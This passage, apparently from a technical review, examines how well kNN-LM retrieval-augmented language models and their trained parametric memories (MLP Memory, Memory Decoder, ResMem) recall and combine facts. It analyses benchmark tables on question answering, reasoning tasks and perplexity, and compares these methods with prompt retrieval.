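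The scores of Flan-T5, Fusion-in-Decoder and ATLAS rose with the number of necessary statements, while those of the kNN-LM and REALM did not change. REALM's result is more informative than the kNN-LM's because REALM's layers process the retrieved text and it had been trained to answer questions. Like the kNN-LM, however, it never processes two retrieved statements together, so its result supports the argument that separate votes prevent a system from joining facts. But REALM nearly always chose from the first few statements, which the test lists in order of importance, and this may also explain its flat score.

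These are the scores when each system ran its own search:

| System | Science questions (word overlap) | Yes-or-no questions (accuracy) | Choosing the right sentence (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | 8.1 | 23.9 | 62.7 |
| REALM | 13.1 | 46.8 | 71.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 27.3 | 47.0 | 67.7 |
| ATLAS | 33.1 | 53.7 | 85.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 39.7 | 67.3 | 91.6 |

The kNN-LM came last on every test, but it was the only system never trained to answer questions. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was far below the 50% expected from guessing, which weak reasoning alone cannot explain. It may have mishandled the format.

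The last column is a fairer comparison because its task is close to ordinary language modelling. The system had to give the true sentence a higher probability than up to four alternatives. The kNN-LM still came last, but only five points behind Fusion-in-Decoder.

In one item, the model had to complete "The mass of earth causes the pull of gravity on" with either "earth" or "newton". It chose "newton", even though it had retrieved "The mass of a planet causes the pull of gravity on that planet" and "Earth is a kind of planet". A reader could infer the answer from these two sentences. But the closest match in wording is "The mass of a planet causes the pull of gravity on", and the token stored for that context is "that", which does not raise the probability of "earth".

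Models that read the statements also had trouble. Contriever, the search system used with ATLAS and Flan-T5, found only 47% of the necessary statements for the science questions, even when it was given the number to find. Flan-T5 answered 19% of the questions correctly when Contriever missed a necessary statement and 34% when it found them all, though it found them all for only 50 of the 340 questions. Model size made a large difference. A Flan-T5 model with 11 billion parameters scored 51.8 when it had to combine statements, not far below the 59.7 it scored when given the conclusion.

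### Three larger models and twenty tasks

Geng and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B as base models and built two datastores for each, called Wiki and Math. Wiki has 610 million tokens, but only 140 million come from Wikipedia. Another 443 million come from news, and the rest from film and product reviews. Math has 200 million tokens from 3,940 mathematics textbooks.

For each model and datastore, they chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity on matching text, then kept those settings for every task. The best λ was 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for the other two models.

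Llama-2's perplexity fell from 10.63 to 9.74 on Wikipedia text with the Wiki datastore, and from 7.90 to 7.23 on textbooks with the Math datastore. The newer models' perplexity fell by between 1% and 4%. Using the wrong datastore for the text always raised perplexity.

Much of the gain again came from repeated phrases. When Geng and colleagues removed test documents that shared an eight-token sequence with the datastore, the reduction in Llama-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text shrank from 8% to 1%. They write that retrieval still lowered perplexity after this filtering, but in their table Mistral's perplexity rose slightly on both kinds of text. So even at predicting text, the datastores helped the newer models little when the text was new.

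Geng and colleagues divided the tasks into nine that they considered memory-intensive and eleven that required reasoning. In seven of the nine, the model must identify the sentiment, political slant or topic of a text. On these seven tasks, the Wiki datastore raised accuracy by up to 2.4 points in 15 of the 21 comparisons across the three models, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in three.

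These gains are fragile. In the 2024 preprint by Geng and colleagues, the Wiki datastore lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons on two sets of film reviews. The scores for the same two sets are different in the version published in 2025, where the datastore raised accuracy in all six comparisons.

Some gains had little to do with what the retrieved text meant. Llama-2 wrongly classified a review that called a film "humorous, artsy, and even cute" as negative, and retrieval from the Math datastore corrected the error. One of the retrieved neighbours was a remark about the Intermediate Value Theorem in which the next word was "good". Geng and colleagues call this a coincidence.

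In the other two memory-intensive tasks, the model must judge whether one sentence implies another, which arguably requires some reasoning. On one of them, the Wiki datastore lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 70.76% to 61.37%, a larger fall than on any of the reasoning tasks. On the other, it raised Llama-3's accuracy by 7 points and lowered Mistral's by nearly 4. However, every score on that task is a multiple of 1/56, which suggests that the test has only 56 items. If so, Llama-3 got four more answers right and Mistral got two fewer.

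### Small losses on the reasoning tasks

Each entry gives the score without retrieval, then with the Wiki datastore:

| Task | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.18 → 22.53 | 23.64 → 24.00 | 20.63 → 20.58 |
| HotpotQA (questions joining two facts) | 22.72 → 22.53 | 25.14 → 24.48 | 20.96 → 20.80 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 41.81 → 38.31 | 44.88 → 43.94 | 46.42 → 46.16 |
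| ARC-Easy | 57.49 → 57.41 | 58.83 → 58.59 | 60.94 → 60.61 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.00 → 56.20 | 55.80 → 53.80 | 58.80 → 57.40 |
| MMLU | 39.22 → 38.68 | 42.67 → 42.32 | 41.91 → 41.80 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 69.37 → 70.32 | 73.95 → 73.95 | 74.19 → 74.66 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 64.46 → 63.67 | 65.99 → 64.71 | 69.08 → 68.21 |
| DROP (arithmetic on a passage) | 32.39 → 32.14 | 45.55 → 45.02 | 46.93 → 46.69 |
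| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.83 → 12.05 | 45.72 → 44.28 | 36.30 → 36.45 |
| BBH (mixed puzzles) | 30.69 → 32.08 | 39.67 → 39.01 | 43.37 → 42.69 |

Scores fell in 27 of the 33 comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one. On average they fell by about half a point, and only seven changed by a point or more. Llama-2 had the biggest falls, 3.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 2.8 on GSM8K, but it also gained 1.4 points on BBH. Geng and colleagues describe a three-point fall on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but in their table no score on either changed by more than 0.66 points with this datastore.

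The Math datastore lowered scores in 29 of 33 comparisons. Although it is a library of mathematics textbooks, it lowered Llama-2's GSM8K score to 13.48, a smaller drop than Wiki caused.

Geng and colleagues found that falls this consistent were unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007 with Wiki and 0.000001 with Math). The improvement on the memory-intensive tasks was barely significant with Wiki (p = 0.036) and not significant with Math (p = 0.661). These significance tests are evidence of a consistent direction but not of a large effect. The three models answered the same questions, so their results aren't fully independent.

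Most of these tasks are weak tests of whether a model can combine retrieved facts. In GSM8K, DROP and BBH, the input already contains the facts, and HellaSwag and Winogrande require only common sense beyond the input. A datastore can do little on such tasks except interfere, and long answers give it more chances to do so. If it caused a serious error at one token in a thousand, a 100-token solution would go wrong almost 10% of the time. This may be why Llama-2, with the largest λ, lost so much on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues attributed Mistral's small gain on GSM8K to randomness because its settings barely change the predictions, but the same reasoning applies to Mistral's small losses.

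Scores hardly changed on HotpotQA, which tests the combination of facts most directly, and did not improve consistently on Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough. A failure to combine facts would explain the HotpotQA result but would not easily explain the Natural Questions result. The datastore may have lacked the answers, since it contained only about a twentieth as much Wikipedia text as the largest datastore of 2019.

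### Two wrong answers

Geng and colleagues also examined individual mistakes. In the earlier question about an actor who was in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, the datastore changed the correct answer, Don S. Davis, to Michael Shanks. The search looked for contexts in which an actor's name was likely to come next. One neighbour, about the last episode "before actor", supplied "Christopher". Another, about an "original SG-1 member", supplied "Jack". A third, a list of the first season's regular cast, continued with "Michael".

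All three passages are relevant to only half of the question. None mentions *Twin Peaks*, and no vote depends on whether the actor appeared in it. The base model's prediction must already have been uncertain, because under the override condition at λ = 0.2 even unanimous neighbours could overturn a lead of at most 0.25, and these neighbours were split. The mistake is therefore better described as interference with an uncertain prediction than as a failure to combine two retrieved facts, since the system never retrieved the second fact.

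In the other example, the question is how many musical instruments someone has if they have three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The base model correctly answered 11. The Math datastore supplied "10" from a problem about the shortest route between several points, "10" from a question about password length and "14" from another route problem, and the system answered 10.

The search correctly found contexts in which a number came next, but those numbers were answers to other problems. It could have retrieved "11" only if that number happened to follow a similar context. This example shows why lookup can't replace counting, but it is not typical of the overall results. The Math datastore slightly raised the scores of two of the three models on BBH, the collection that includes this question.

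Other mistakes involved recall, which a datastore is supposed to improve, rather than reasoning. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the base model gave the correct answer, Tesco. The retrieved neighbours included "Asda", which had followed the words "Supermarket giant", and the system changed its answer to Asda. In another case, frequent mentions of the B-25 bomber displaced the correct answer, B-17.

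### Tuning the weight on the tasks

Geng and colleagues had tuned λ for perplexity, so it may have been wrong for these tasks. To check, they used the Wiki datastore and a small set of examples to find the λ that gave the correct answers the highest probability. They started the search at 0.5 and tried different temperatures and numbers of neighbours. The best λ was about zero for OpenBookQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 0.19, 0.22 and 0.09 for three sentiment tasks.

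The comparison slightly favours the sentiment tasks. Each label there had several acceptable words, and the procedure counted only the one that the system predicted best. Even so, the result for the question-answering tasks is striking, as the slope of the average log-probability at λ = 0 makes clear:

slope = average of [p_kNN(w) / p_base(w)] − 1

Here w is the correct token. The average log-probability is concave in λ, so the best weight is zero only if this ratio averages 1 or less. Suppose that, for one correct token in fifty, the base model gives a probability of 0.001 and the neighbours give 0.1. The ratio for that token is 100, which alone brings the average to at least 2, so some mixing would help. A best weight near zero therefore means that the neighbours almost never gave a much higher probability to a correct token that the base model had given a low one.

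Retrieval had plenty of room to improve the base model's predictions. In a related test, the base model's perplexity on the correct answers was between 113 and 256. Most likely, the search rarely found the correct tokens, either because the datastore lacked the facts or because the query did not match the contexts that contained them. Changing λ cannot fix that, but the result also does not show what would happen if the right facts were among the neighbours.

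### Placing the answers in the datastore

Geng and colleagues addressed retrieval failures by building datastores from the questions and answers of three tasks, including the test questions. This ensured that the correct answer was always among the neighbours:

| Task | Perplexity of the correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 → 9.41 | 55.80 → 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 → 8.91 | 23.64 → 46.40 |
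| HotpotQA | 158.26 → 8.15 | 25.14 → 49.85 |

The OpenBookQA score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The other two scores measure how many words the system's answer shares with the correct one. Because all these scores stayed far below 100, Geng and colleagues concluded that retrieval errors can't fully explain the reasoning failure, and that the result places an upper bound on how well a kNN-LM can reason.

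The test measures recall, because a system that has stored a question together with its answer only needs to copy the answer. Neither a low score nor a perfect one would show whether the system can reason.

A small λ is enough to explain the low scores. Geng and colleagues don't state the value for this test, but the scores without retrieval are exactly those of Llama-3, for which they used 0.1 elsewhere. The reported perplexities, between 8.15 and 9.41, also fit 0.1. If all the neighbours' probability went to the right token, the mixture would give that token a probability of at least λ, so perplexity would be at most 1/λ, which is 10 at λ = 0.1 and 5 at λ = 0.2. A λ of 0.1 would therefore produce the reported perplexities if the right token received nearly all the neighbours' probability, while a larger λ would fit only if it received much less.

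When the neighbours have a weight of only 0.1, the combined model can still prefer a wrong answer that the base model was confident in, even if every neighbour is right. If the base model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.01, mixing cuts the perplexity of the right answer from 100 to about 9, but the wrong answer is still more likely, at 0.36 compared with 0.109.

The same weight can produce 95.60% on OpenBookQA because the system only has to choose among fixed options. It compares the probability of each option's text, corrected for how common that text is in general. Mixing made each token of the correct answers about 27 times as likely on average, while a wrong option loses at most a tenth of its probability per token. The correct option therefore nearly always scores highest, even if the system would not have written it unprompted.

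A more direct test of reasoning would store the two supporting facts without the question or its answer, try several values of λ, and compare the results with those of the same model given the facts in its input. The experiment by BehnamGhader and colleagues comes closest to this, but its models differed in training as well as in how they used the statements.

### Mixing and prompting with the same text

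*Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (2024) provides a better comparison, although its main purpose was to test a new method. It gave Llama-2-Chat models access to a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, either through output mixing (the kNN-LM) or by placing passages in the prompt. Both versions first searched for relevant passages. The kNN-LM then looked for neighbours in the best 40, while the prompt contained only the best three, so the kNN-LM had more text to draw on.

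| Test | 7B: alone | 7B: mixing | 7B: prompt | 70B: alone | 70B: mixing | 70B: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 63.4 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 42.4 | 48.4 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| HotpotQA | 30.6 | 33.5 | 44.1 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 52.5 |
| MMLU | 37.2 | 37.6 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 45.1 |
| Accuracy of biographies | 27.2 | 30.6 | 56.5 | 34.2 | 36.1 | 52.9 |

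The score on the three question-answering sets is the percentage of outputs that contain a correct answer. With the 70-billion-parameter model, prompt retrieval gained 13.0 points on HotpotQA and mixing gained 0.7. The gains were 5.3 and 1.1 on Natural Questions, and 1.5 and 0.6 on TriviaQA. Mixing fell furthest behind on HotpotQA, the one set designed to require two facts. This is the best evidence in these studies that reading the passages helps a model combine them in a way that mixing does not.

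The biography results complicate that interpretation. Writing a biography mostly requires recalling facts about one person, yet prompt retrieval improved accuracy by 18.7 points and mixing by only 1.9. Mixing was therefore also weaker at recall, which probably explains some of its deficit on HotpotQA. Using the same settings for every task may also have limited mixing.

Mixing did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. An answer's score is its similarity to true reference answers minus its similarity to false ones. By one of the two similarity measures, the 7-billion-parameter model scored −0.02 alone, 0.13 with mixing and −0.34 with prompt retrieval. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.14 alone, 0.08 with mixing and −0.13 with prompt retrieval. According to the study, a model that reads passages about myths or astrology may take them as evidence.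 Mixing limits the retrieved text's influence on the output, which can be an advantage when that text is misleading.

*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) added fine-tuning to the comparison. Its scores without retrieval match those of Geng and colleagues, but its datastore, built from a full copy of Wikipedia, was much larger. One version of fine-tuning adjusted all of the model's weights on the same text, and the other, LoRA, trained a small set of added weights.

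| Method | Llama-2: Natural Questions | Llama-2: HotpotQA | Mistral: Natural Questions | Mistral: HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.18 | 22.72 | 20.63 | 20.96 |
| kNN-LM | 23.16 | 22.66 | 21.05 | 21.20 |
| Prompt retrieval | 14.60 | 19.60 | 22.56 | 29.77 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 12.90 | 15.49 | 12.16 | 16.04 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 17.88 | 17.18 | 18.17 | 16.23 |

The kNN-LM barely changed the scores even with all of Wikipedia in the datastore, so missing facts can't be the only reason for the earlier results. The neighbours may have had too little influence, with their weight λ set to 0.1, or the search may have failed to find the right entries, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

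Adding retrieved passages to the prompt raised Mistral's HotpotQA score by almost 9 points but lowered Llama-2's by 3, so it does not reliably help a model that has not been trained to use them. Fine-tuning lowered both models' HotpotQA scores but raised their TriviaQA scores. It trained the models to predict raw Wikipedia text, not to answer questions from retrieved passages, so the comparison does not show how well they would do with the latter training.

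For perplexity, the ranking can be different. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, compared the same approaches on WikiText-103:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| Prompt retrieval | 18.46 | 11.21 |
| kNN-LM | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 14.76 | 10.16 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 18.63 | 10.67 |

Here the kNN-LM clearly beat prompt retrieval with the small model and matched it with the large one. On nine classification tasks, however, the kNN-LM averaged 67.24% accuracy, compared with 67.45% for the base model. Ranking the methods by perplexity would have been a poor way to predict the question-answering results, where mixing usually gained much less than prompt retrieval.

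None of these studies uses the same base model and the same retrieved text to compare mixing, prompting, and training the model to read retrieved passages. None of them tests a model trained to reason at length before answering. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to larger models. The results for Llama-2-Chat 70B suggest that size alone does not help mixing, but that model dates from 2023 and is far behind current ones.

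### Datastores made from the task itself

A datastore matched closely to a task can still raise scores. *Rethinking Reasoning in LLMs* tested this with two models of about a billion parameters each, after a general Wikipedia datastore did not help. For GSM8K and MMLU, it stored the training questions with their answers. For TriviaQA, it built a separate datastore for each question from the documents supplied as evidence. These datastores raised scores by an average of 4.48% for the LLaMA model and 2.78% for Gemma.

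The study tested up to 60 combinations of settings for each task and reported the best result, which probably overstates the gains. A datastore of worked solutions can also supply the usual layout and wording of an answer, so GSM8K scores can rise without better reasoning.

One of the study's examples, which used the general Wikipedia datastore, shows this division of labour. The problem is to find what Eliza earns for 45 hours at $10 an hour, with 1.2 times that rate after the first 40 hours. The system correctly wrote 400 + 60 = 460. The neighbours displayed for this solution supplied a dollar sign, the word "per", an equals sign and a multiplication sign, the last from a passage that began "10 minutes will consume 40". None of them supplied a result, so the base model had to do the arithmetic.

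## Networks trained to imitate the retriever, 2025 and 2026

Once a datastore is complete, the neighbour distribution depends only on the text so far. Developers can therefore compute it in advance for many contexts and train a network to predict it for new ones. The memorising networks of 2019 had failed to replace a datastore, but they learned only the single token that followed each context. In 2025, two systems from the same laboratory, MLP Memory (Wei and colleagues) and Memory Decoder (Cao and colleagues), learned the neighbour distributions instead. Such a network is a parametric memory, because it stores what it has learned in its parameters and does not search a datastore when in use.

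### Training on saved search results

The developers first build a datastore from a collection of text, as for a kNN-LM. They then use every context in the collection as a query, discard the entry that came from that same position, and save the resulting neighbour distribution. The memory learns to minimise, at each position,

L = β · KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) + (1 − β) · [−log p_mem(w)]

Here p_mem is the memory's distribution and w is the token that came next. The first term penalises differences from the search result, and the second is the ordinary next-token loss. MLP Memory sets β to 0.4 and Memory Decoder sets it to 0.5.

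Because p_kNN doesn't change during training, the two terms push the memory towards a weighted average of the neighbour distribution and the true token. For example, if the true token is "Illinois" and the neighbours give 0.6 to "Illinois" and 0.4 to "Hawaii", then at β = 0.5 the memory's target is 0.8 for "Illinois" and 0.2 for "Hawaii". A memorising network's target would be 1 for "Illinois" and 0 for "Hawaii".

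After training, the developers can delete the datastore. The memory's output replaces the neighbour distribution in the usual weighted average with the base model's output.

Wei and colleagues estimate that a datastore for 5 billion tokens would take up 40 terabytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for their memory. Their system began answering 5.6 times as fast as a kNN-LM and 2.5 times as fast as prompt retrieval. Unlike a datastore, however, their memory needs further training to add or delete a document.

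### One context vector or the whole text

MLP Memory takes a single context vector from the base model and passes it through eight feed-forward layers with about a billion parameters. It has no attention of its own, so it depends on the base model to relate the words of the text to each other. It worked best with a vector from about 70% of the way up the base model, whereas the kNN-LM had worked best with one from the last block.

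Memory Decoder is a small transformer that runs in parallel with the base model. It takes tokens as input rather than the base model's vectors, so one memory can work with any model that splits text into the same tokens. It needs more computation than a few feed-forward layers, but in Cao and colleagues' test it added only 28% to the base model's running time, compared with 51% for prompt retrieval and 117% for a kNN-LM.

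Both designs weaken the part of the 2021 objection that depends on retrieved entries voting separately. A parametric memory has no separate entries, and its layers may combine what it learned from different passages. However, it learns from search results that are still sums of separate votes, and its output is still combined with the base model's only at the end.

### Better scores than the search they imitate

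Wei and colleagues tested MLP Memory on five sets of questions, using Wikipedia as the source for every method. These are the scores with Mistral-7B as the base model:

| Test | Base model | kNN-LM | Prompt retrieval | MLP Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.63 | 21.05 | 22.56 | 25.20 |
| WebQuestions | 29.28 | 30.51 | 24.90 | 37.45 |
| TriviaQA | 57.65 | 57.77 | 54.21 | 60.99 |
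| TruthfulQA | 32.09 | 32.33 | 35.47 | 32.54 |
| HotpotQA | 20.96 | 21.20 | 29.77 | 24.14 |

MLP Memory had the best average, but prompt retrieval beat it by more than 5 points on HotpotQA's two-fact questions. With Llama-2, prompt retrieval lowered the HotpotQA score, and MLP Memory did best, at 25.69.

MLP Memory imitates the kNN-LM's retriever, yet with Mistral it raised the average score by 3.9 points, while the kNN-LM raised it by less than half a point. The mixing weights explain part of the difference. Wei and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 for the kNN-LM but tuned it separately on each task for MLP Memory. On HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, the best weights for MLP Memory were between 0.35 and 0.55. MLP Memory was also trained on the next-token loss, and its distributions are smoother than the neighbours', which may make a larger weight safer.

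Cao and colleagues ran a useful control for Memory Decoder. They mixed the base model with an ordinary network of the same size as the memory, trained on WikiText-103 without any neighbour distributions. The perplexities were:

| System | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| With an ordinary small model | 15.95 | 12.30 |
| With a datastore (kNN-LM) | 15.62 | 11.30 |
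| With Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 10.93 |

The neighbour distributions helped, and a network trained on them could replace the datastore. But an ordinary small model, trained without them, gave 78% of Memory Decoder's gain with GPT-2 Small and 60% with GPT-2 XL, so much of the improvement came from adding a second model trained on the right kind of text.

Results were similar in specialised fields. A single memory with half a billion parameters lowered the average perplexity of Qwen2.5 models on medical, financial and legal text. Perplexity fell from 14.30 to 4.06 for the smallest model and from 5.85 to 3.46 for the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. Mixing in the memory's predictions removed most of the difference between the models, so the memory must have supplied most of the successful predictions.

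On nine classification tasks, Memory Decoder raised average accuracy from 67.45% to 69.79%, while the kNN-LM lowered it slightly. About three quarters of the gain came from nine more correct answers on one implication task, apparently the same 56-item test that Geng and colleagues used. MLP Memory, tested on the same nine tasks with Mistral, scored 73.07%, compared with 67.86% for the base model, 68.50% for the kNN-LM and 70.79% for prompt retrieval. It gained 5 and 7 points on the two implication tasks, which Wei and colleagues call "reasoning-intensive". The 7-point gain amounts to only four items, and on the other task prompt retrieval scored higher than MLP Memory.

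### A memory with 6.9 billion parameters

In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, published in July 2026, Wei, Cao and colleagues trained memories with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They computed neighbour distributions for the 207 billion tokens of the Pile, the collection used to train the open Pythia models. To make this possible, they compressed each key from 4,096 numbers to 256, divided the search among many processors, and saved only the tokens with a meaningful share of the probability, about 65 per position. They then trained each memory on 300 billion tokens, about one and a half passes through the Pile.

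Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, averaged 29.86 over 17 benchmarks on its own and 37.34 with the largest memory. Pythia-12B averaged 37.24, so the smaller model and its memory together scored slightly higher with 39% fewer parameters in total.

Scores for individual tasks show where such a memory helps. In this table the base model is Pythia-6.9B, the same size as the memory, and the last column gives the mixing weight that Wei and colleagues chose for the task:

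| Task | Base model | With memory | Pythia-12B | Memory's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalling one fact** | | | | |
| Natural Questions | 4.68 | 6.32 | 6.32 | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 22.21 | 25.58 | 26.80 | 0.80 |
| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | 14.00 | 15.13 | 14.95 | 0.55 |
| **Joining several facts** | | | | |
| HotpotQA | 8.97 | 11.78 | 11.11 | 1.00 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 20.60 | 21.11 | 20.57 | 0.30 |
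| Bamboogle | 4.00 | 5.60 | 2.40 | 0.55 |
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.11 | 35.67 | 33.45 | 1.00 |
| WinoGrande | 62.98 | 64.72 | 65.59 | 0.85 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 23.04 | 23.04 | 21.97 | 0.00 |

The gains on questions that require combining facts are uneven. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the memory raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score by 5.7 points but the 6.9-billion-parameter model's by only half a point. The Bamboogle scores are all multiples of 0.8, which fits a test of 125 questions, so the improvement there is two more correct answers.

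Scores rose in 47 of 51 comparisons across three sizes of base model, each paired with a memory of its own size. The kNN-LM, by contrast, had lowered most scores on reasoning tasks.

### Whether memory and reasoning come apart

Wei and colleagues argue that ordinary language models store knowledge and reason with the same parameters, whereas the brain uses partly separate systems for the two. Separating them would let developers enlarge the memory alone, replace it for a new field, or reuse it with another model. Their results offer some support. Most of the largest gains came on knowledge tasks, and the median weight given to the memory was 0.80 on those tasks and 0.55 on general ones. One memory also improved every Pythia model they attached it to.

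However, a memory of this size is itself a language model and could reason. It reads the whole text through the same kind of layers as the base model, and it starts from the weights of a Pythia model of the same size. Pythia-6.9B scores 36.30 without a memory, so using it instead of Pythia-410M would gain 6.44 of the 7.48 points that the memory added.

The comparison with Pythia-12B also accounts for parameters but not for the amount of training. If the memory started from a finished Pythia model, it had already trained on 300 billion tokens before it began on another 300 billion. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter network on 600 billion tokens takes about 15% more computation than training Pythia-12B once, not counting the searches.

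The mixing weights are evidence against a clean division of labour between the memory and the base model. On HotpotQA, the memory's weight was 1.00, so the base model had no effect on the answers. The memory alone produced the score of 11.78 and did any joining of facts that the questions required. WinoGrande tests common sense about pronouns more than stored facts, yet the memory received most of the weight there too.

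The weight of 0.00 on LogiQA doesn't show that the base model does the logical reasoning, because every Pythia model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also have four options, and all the scores on them were between 23% and 28%. None of these three tests can show which component does the reasoning, since the models barely beat chance or fail to.

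Wei and colleagues showed that their training has a different effect from ordinary training. For biology and law, they replaced the memory with an equally large model trained on the same text with the same computation, but without neighbour distributions. The biology score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 4.82 to 11.31 with the ordinary model attached and to 20.02 with the memory attached. Its law score rose from 32.67 to 37.98 and 41.91 respectively. Running the same control for the general memory would show how much of the gain on the 17 benchmarks comes from imitating a retriever.

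The extra benefit seems to include better recall of the training text. Given the start of an answer from the biology training set, the memory reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary model. When Wei and colleagues hid a four-word phrase instead, the memory reproduced it in 56.5% of cases, compared with 22.6% for the ordinary model.

With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, prompt retrieval nearly matched the memory on law, scoring 44.38 against 44.42. It trailed on finance, with 42.81 against 47.29, and fell much further behind on biology, with 7.70 against 21.97. The biology memory had trained on examples in the benchmark's own format, which may have taught it the form of the answers as well as their content.

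### Teaching a correction

MLP Memory and Memory Decoder are combined with the base model only after they have been trained. The training loss falls when the memory predicts well, even where the base model is already right, and includes no penalty for overriding the base model's correct answers. Han and colleagues designed ResMem, published in November 2026, to address this.

ResMem replaces the neighbour distributions with the predictions of a teacher, which is the base model itself with retrieved text in its input. A word-overlap search finds passages related to a piece of Wikipedia text. The base model reads the passages and then the text, and Han and colleagues save its 64 most likely next tokens at each position. The student is the same base model without the passages, plus a memory of about 1.5 billion parameters that reads one context vector. For each token w, the memory outputs a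 number s_w, which the system adds to the base model's logit u_w:

p(w) ∝ exp(u_w + γ · s_w)

The scale γ is 1 during training, and Han and colleagues tune it afterwards. The loss has the same two terms as before but applies to this combined prediction, so the memory has nothing to correct where the base model already matches the target.

Suppose the base model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The ideal correction is the logarithm of the ratio of target to base probability, which is −0.69 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. At γ = 1, the corrected probabilities equal the target. At γ = 0.3, they are about 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10, so A is still the most likely token.

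This changes what the memory can learn about combined facts, because the teacher processes the passages in all its layers and can compare them. Its predictions may therefore reflect conclusions that no single passage states. The memory has to reproduce the effect of that reading from one context vector, without the passages. The method also avoids storing a vector for every token. On about a sixty-fourth of Wikipedia, the saved files took up 32 gigabytes instead of 602.

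### Answers corrected and answers broken

A change in average accuracy can hide many changes in both directions. Han and colleagues therefore compared each system's answers with those of the base model, Mistral-7B, on 38,627 questions from five sets:

| Memory | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResMem | 704 | 381 | +323 |
| MLP Memory | 633 | 482 | +151 |
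| Memory Decoder | 124 | 138 | −14 |

The base model answered about 11,600 of the questions correctly. MLP Memory turned roughly 4.1% of those right answers into wrong ones, and ResMem 3.3%. ResMem's net gain is still less than one question in a hundred, and most of its advantage over MLP Memory came from losing 101 fewer right answers.

Han and colleagues attribute much of the damage to how sharply peaked the neighbour distributions are. In MLP Memory's training data, a single token held at least 95% of the neighbours' probability at 87% of positions. The teacher that reads passages gave one token that much probability at only 24% of positions, close to the base model's 22%. A memory that learns to put nearly all its probability on one token will more often override a correct answer when the system mixes its distribution with the base model's.

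Adding corrections to the logits is not always safer. Suppose the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2. If the memory has learned its target exactly, a scale of 0.3 will put the wrong token first whenever the target favours it over the right one by more than 13 to 1. A target that puts 95% of its probability on one token exceeds that ratio, while a teacher with the base model's usual uncertainty will exceed it less often.

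To separate the effect of the teacher from that of the method of combination, Han and colleagues also trained a ResMem-style memory and an MLP-style memory on the same teacher's predictions, in eight small runs each. The ResMem-style memory preserved 96.1% of the base model's right answers and the MLP-style memory 94.1%, so the method of training and combining makes some difference even when the targets are equally smooth. But the ResMem-style memory also corrected fewer errors, 1.5% against 2.3%, and the difference in overall score was too small to be clear. The larger number of corrections in the main comparison therefore probably comes from the teacher.

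Han and colleagues also tried to predict which changes would help. ResMem changed the most likely token at 4.2% of steps, and a small classifier, trained on signals such as the confidence of each prediction, blocked almost half of those changes. Exact-match accuracy rose by 0.07 points, which could be due to chance.

Lower perplexity again did not mean more correct answers. On a separate sample of Wikipedia text, perplexity was 9.96 for the base model, 8.66 for ResMem and 7.44 for MLP Memory, but ResMem answered more questions correctly than MLP Memory.

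### The comparison with prompt retrieval

Han and colleagues also gave the base model five retrieved passages in its prompt. In the table, exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that fully match an accepted answer, and F1 measures word overlap with an accepted answer. The open-domain column averages scores on Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA, and the multi-hop column covers HotpotQA.

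| Method | Open-domain EM | Open-domain F1 | Multi-hop EM | Multi-hop F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.97 | 38.51 | 17.64 | 23.47 |
| Prompt retrieval | 24.54 | 31.87 | 18.51 | 26.27 |
| Memory Decoder | 30.19 | 38.95 | 17.77 | 23.76 |
| MLP Memory | 30.40 | 39.41 | 18.30 | 24.52 |
| ResMem | 30.61 | 39.73 | 19.03 | 26.29 |

Prompt retrieval lost 5.42 points of exact match on open-domain questions but gained 2.80 points of F1 on multi-hop ones. ResMem, which reads no passages when it answers, gained 2.82 points of F1 on the same multi-hop questions. This weakens the case that prompt retrieval gained there because reading passages helps most when a question needs several facts.

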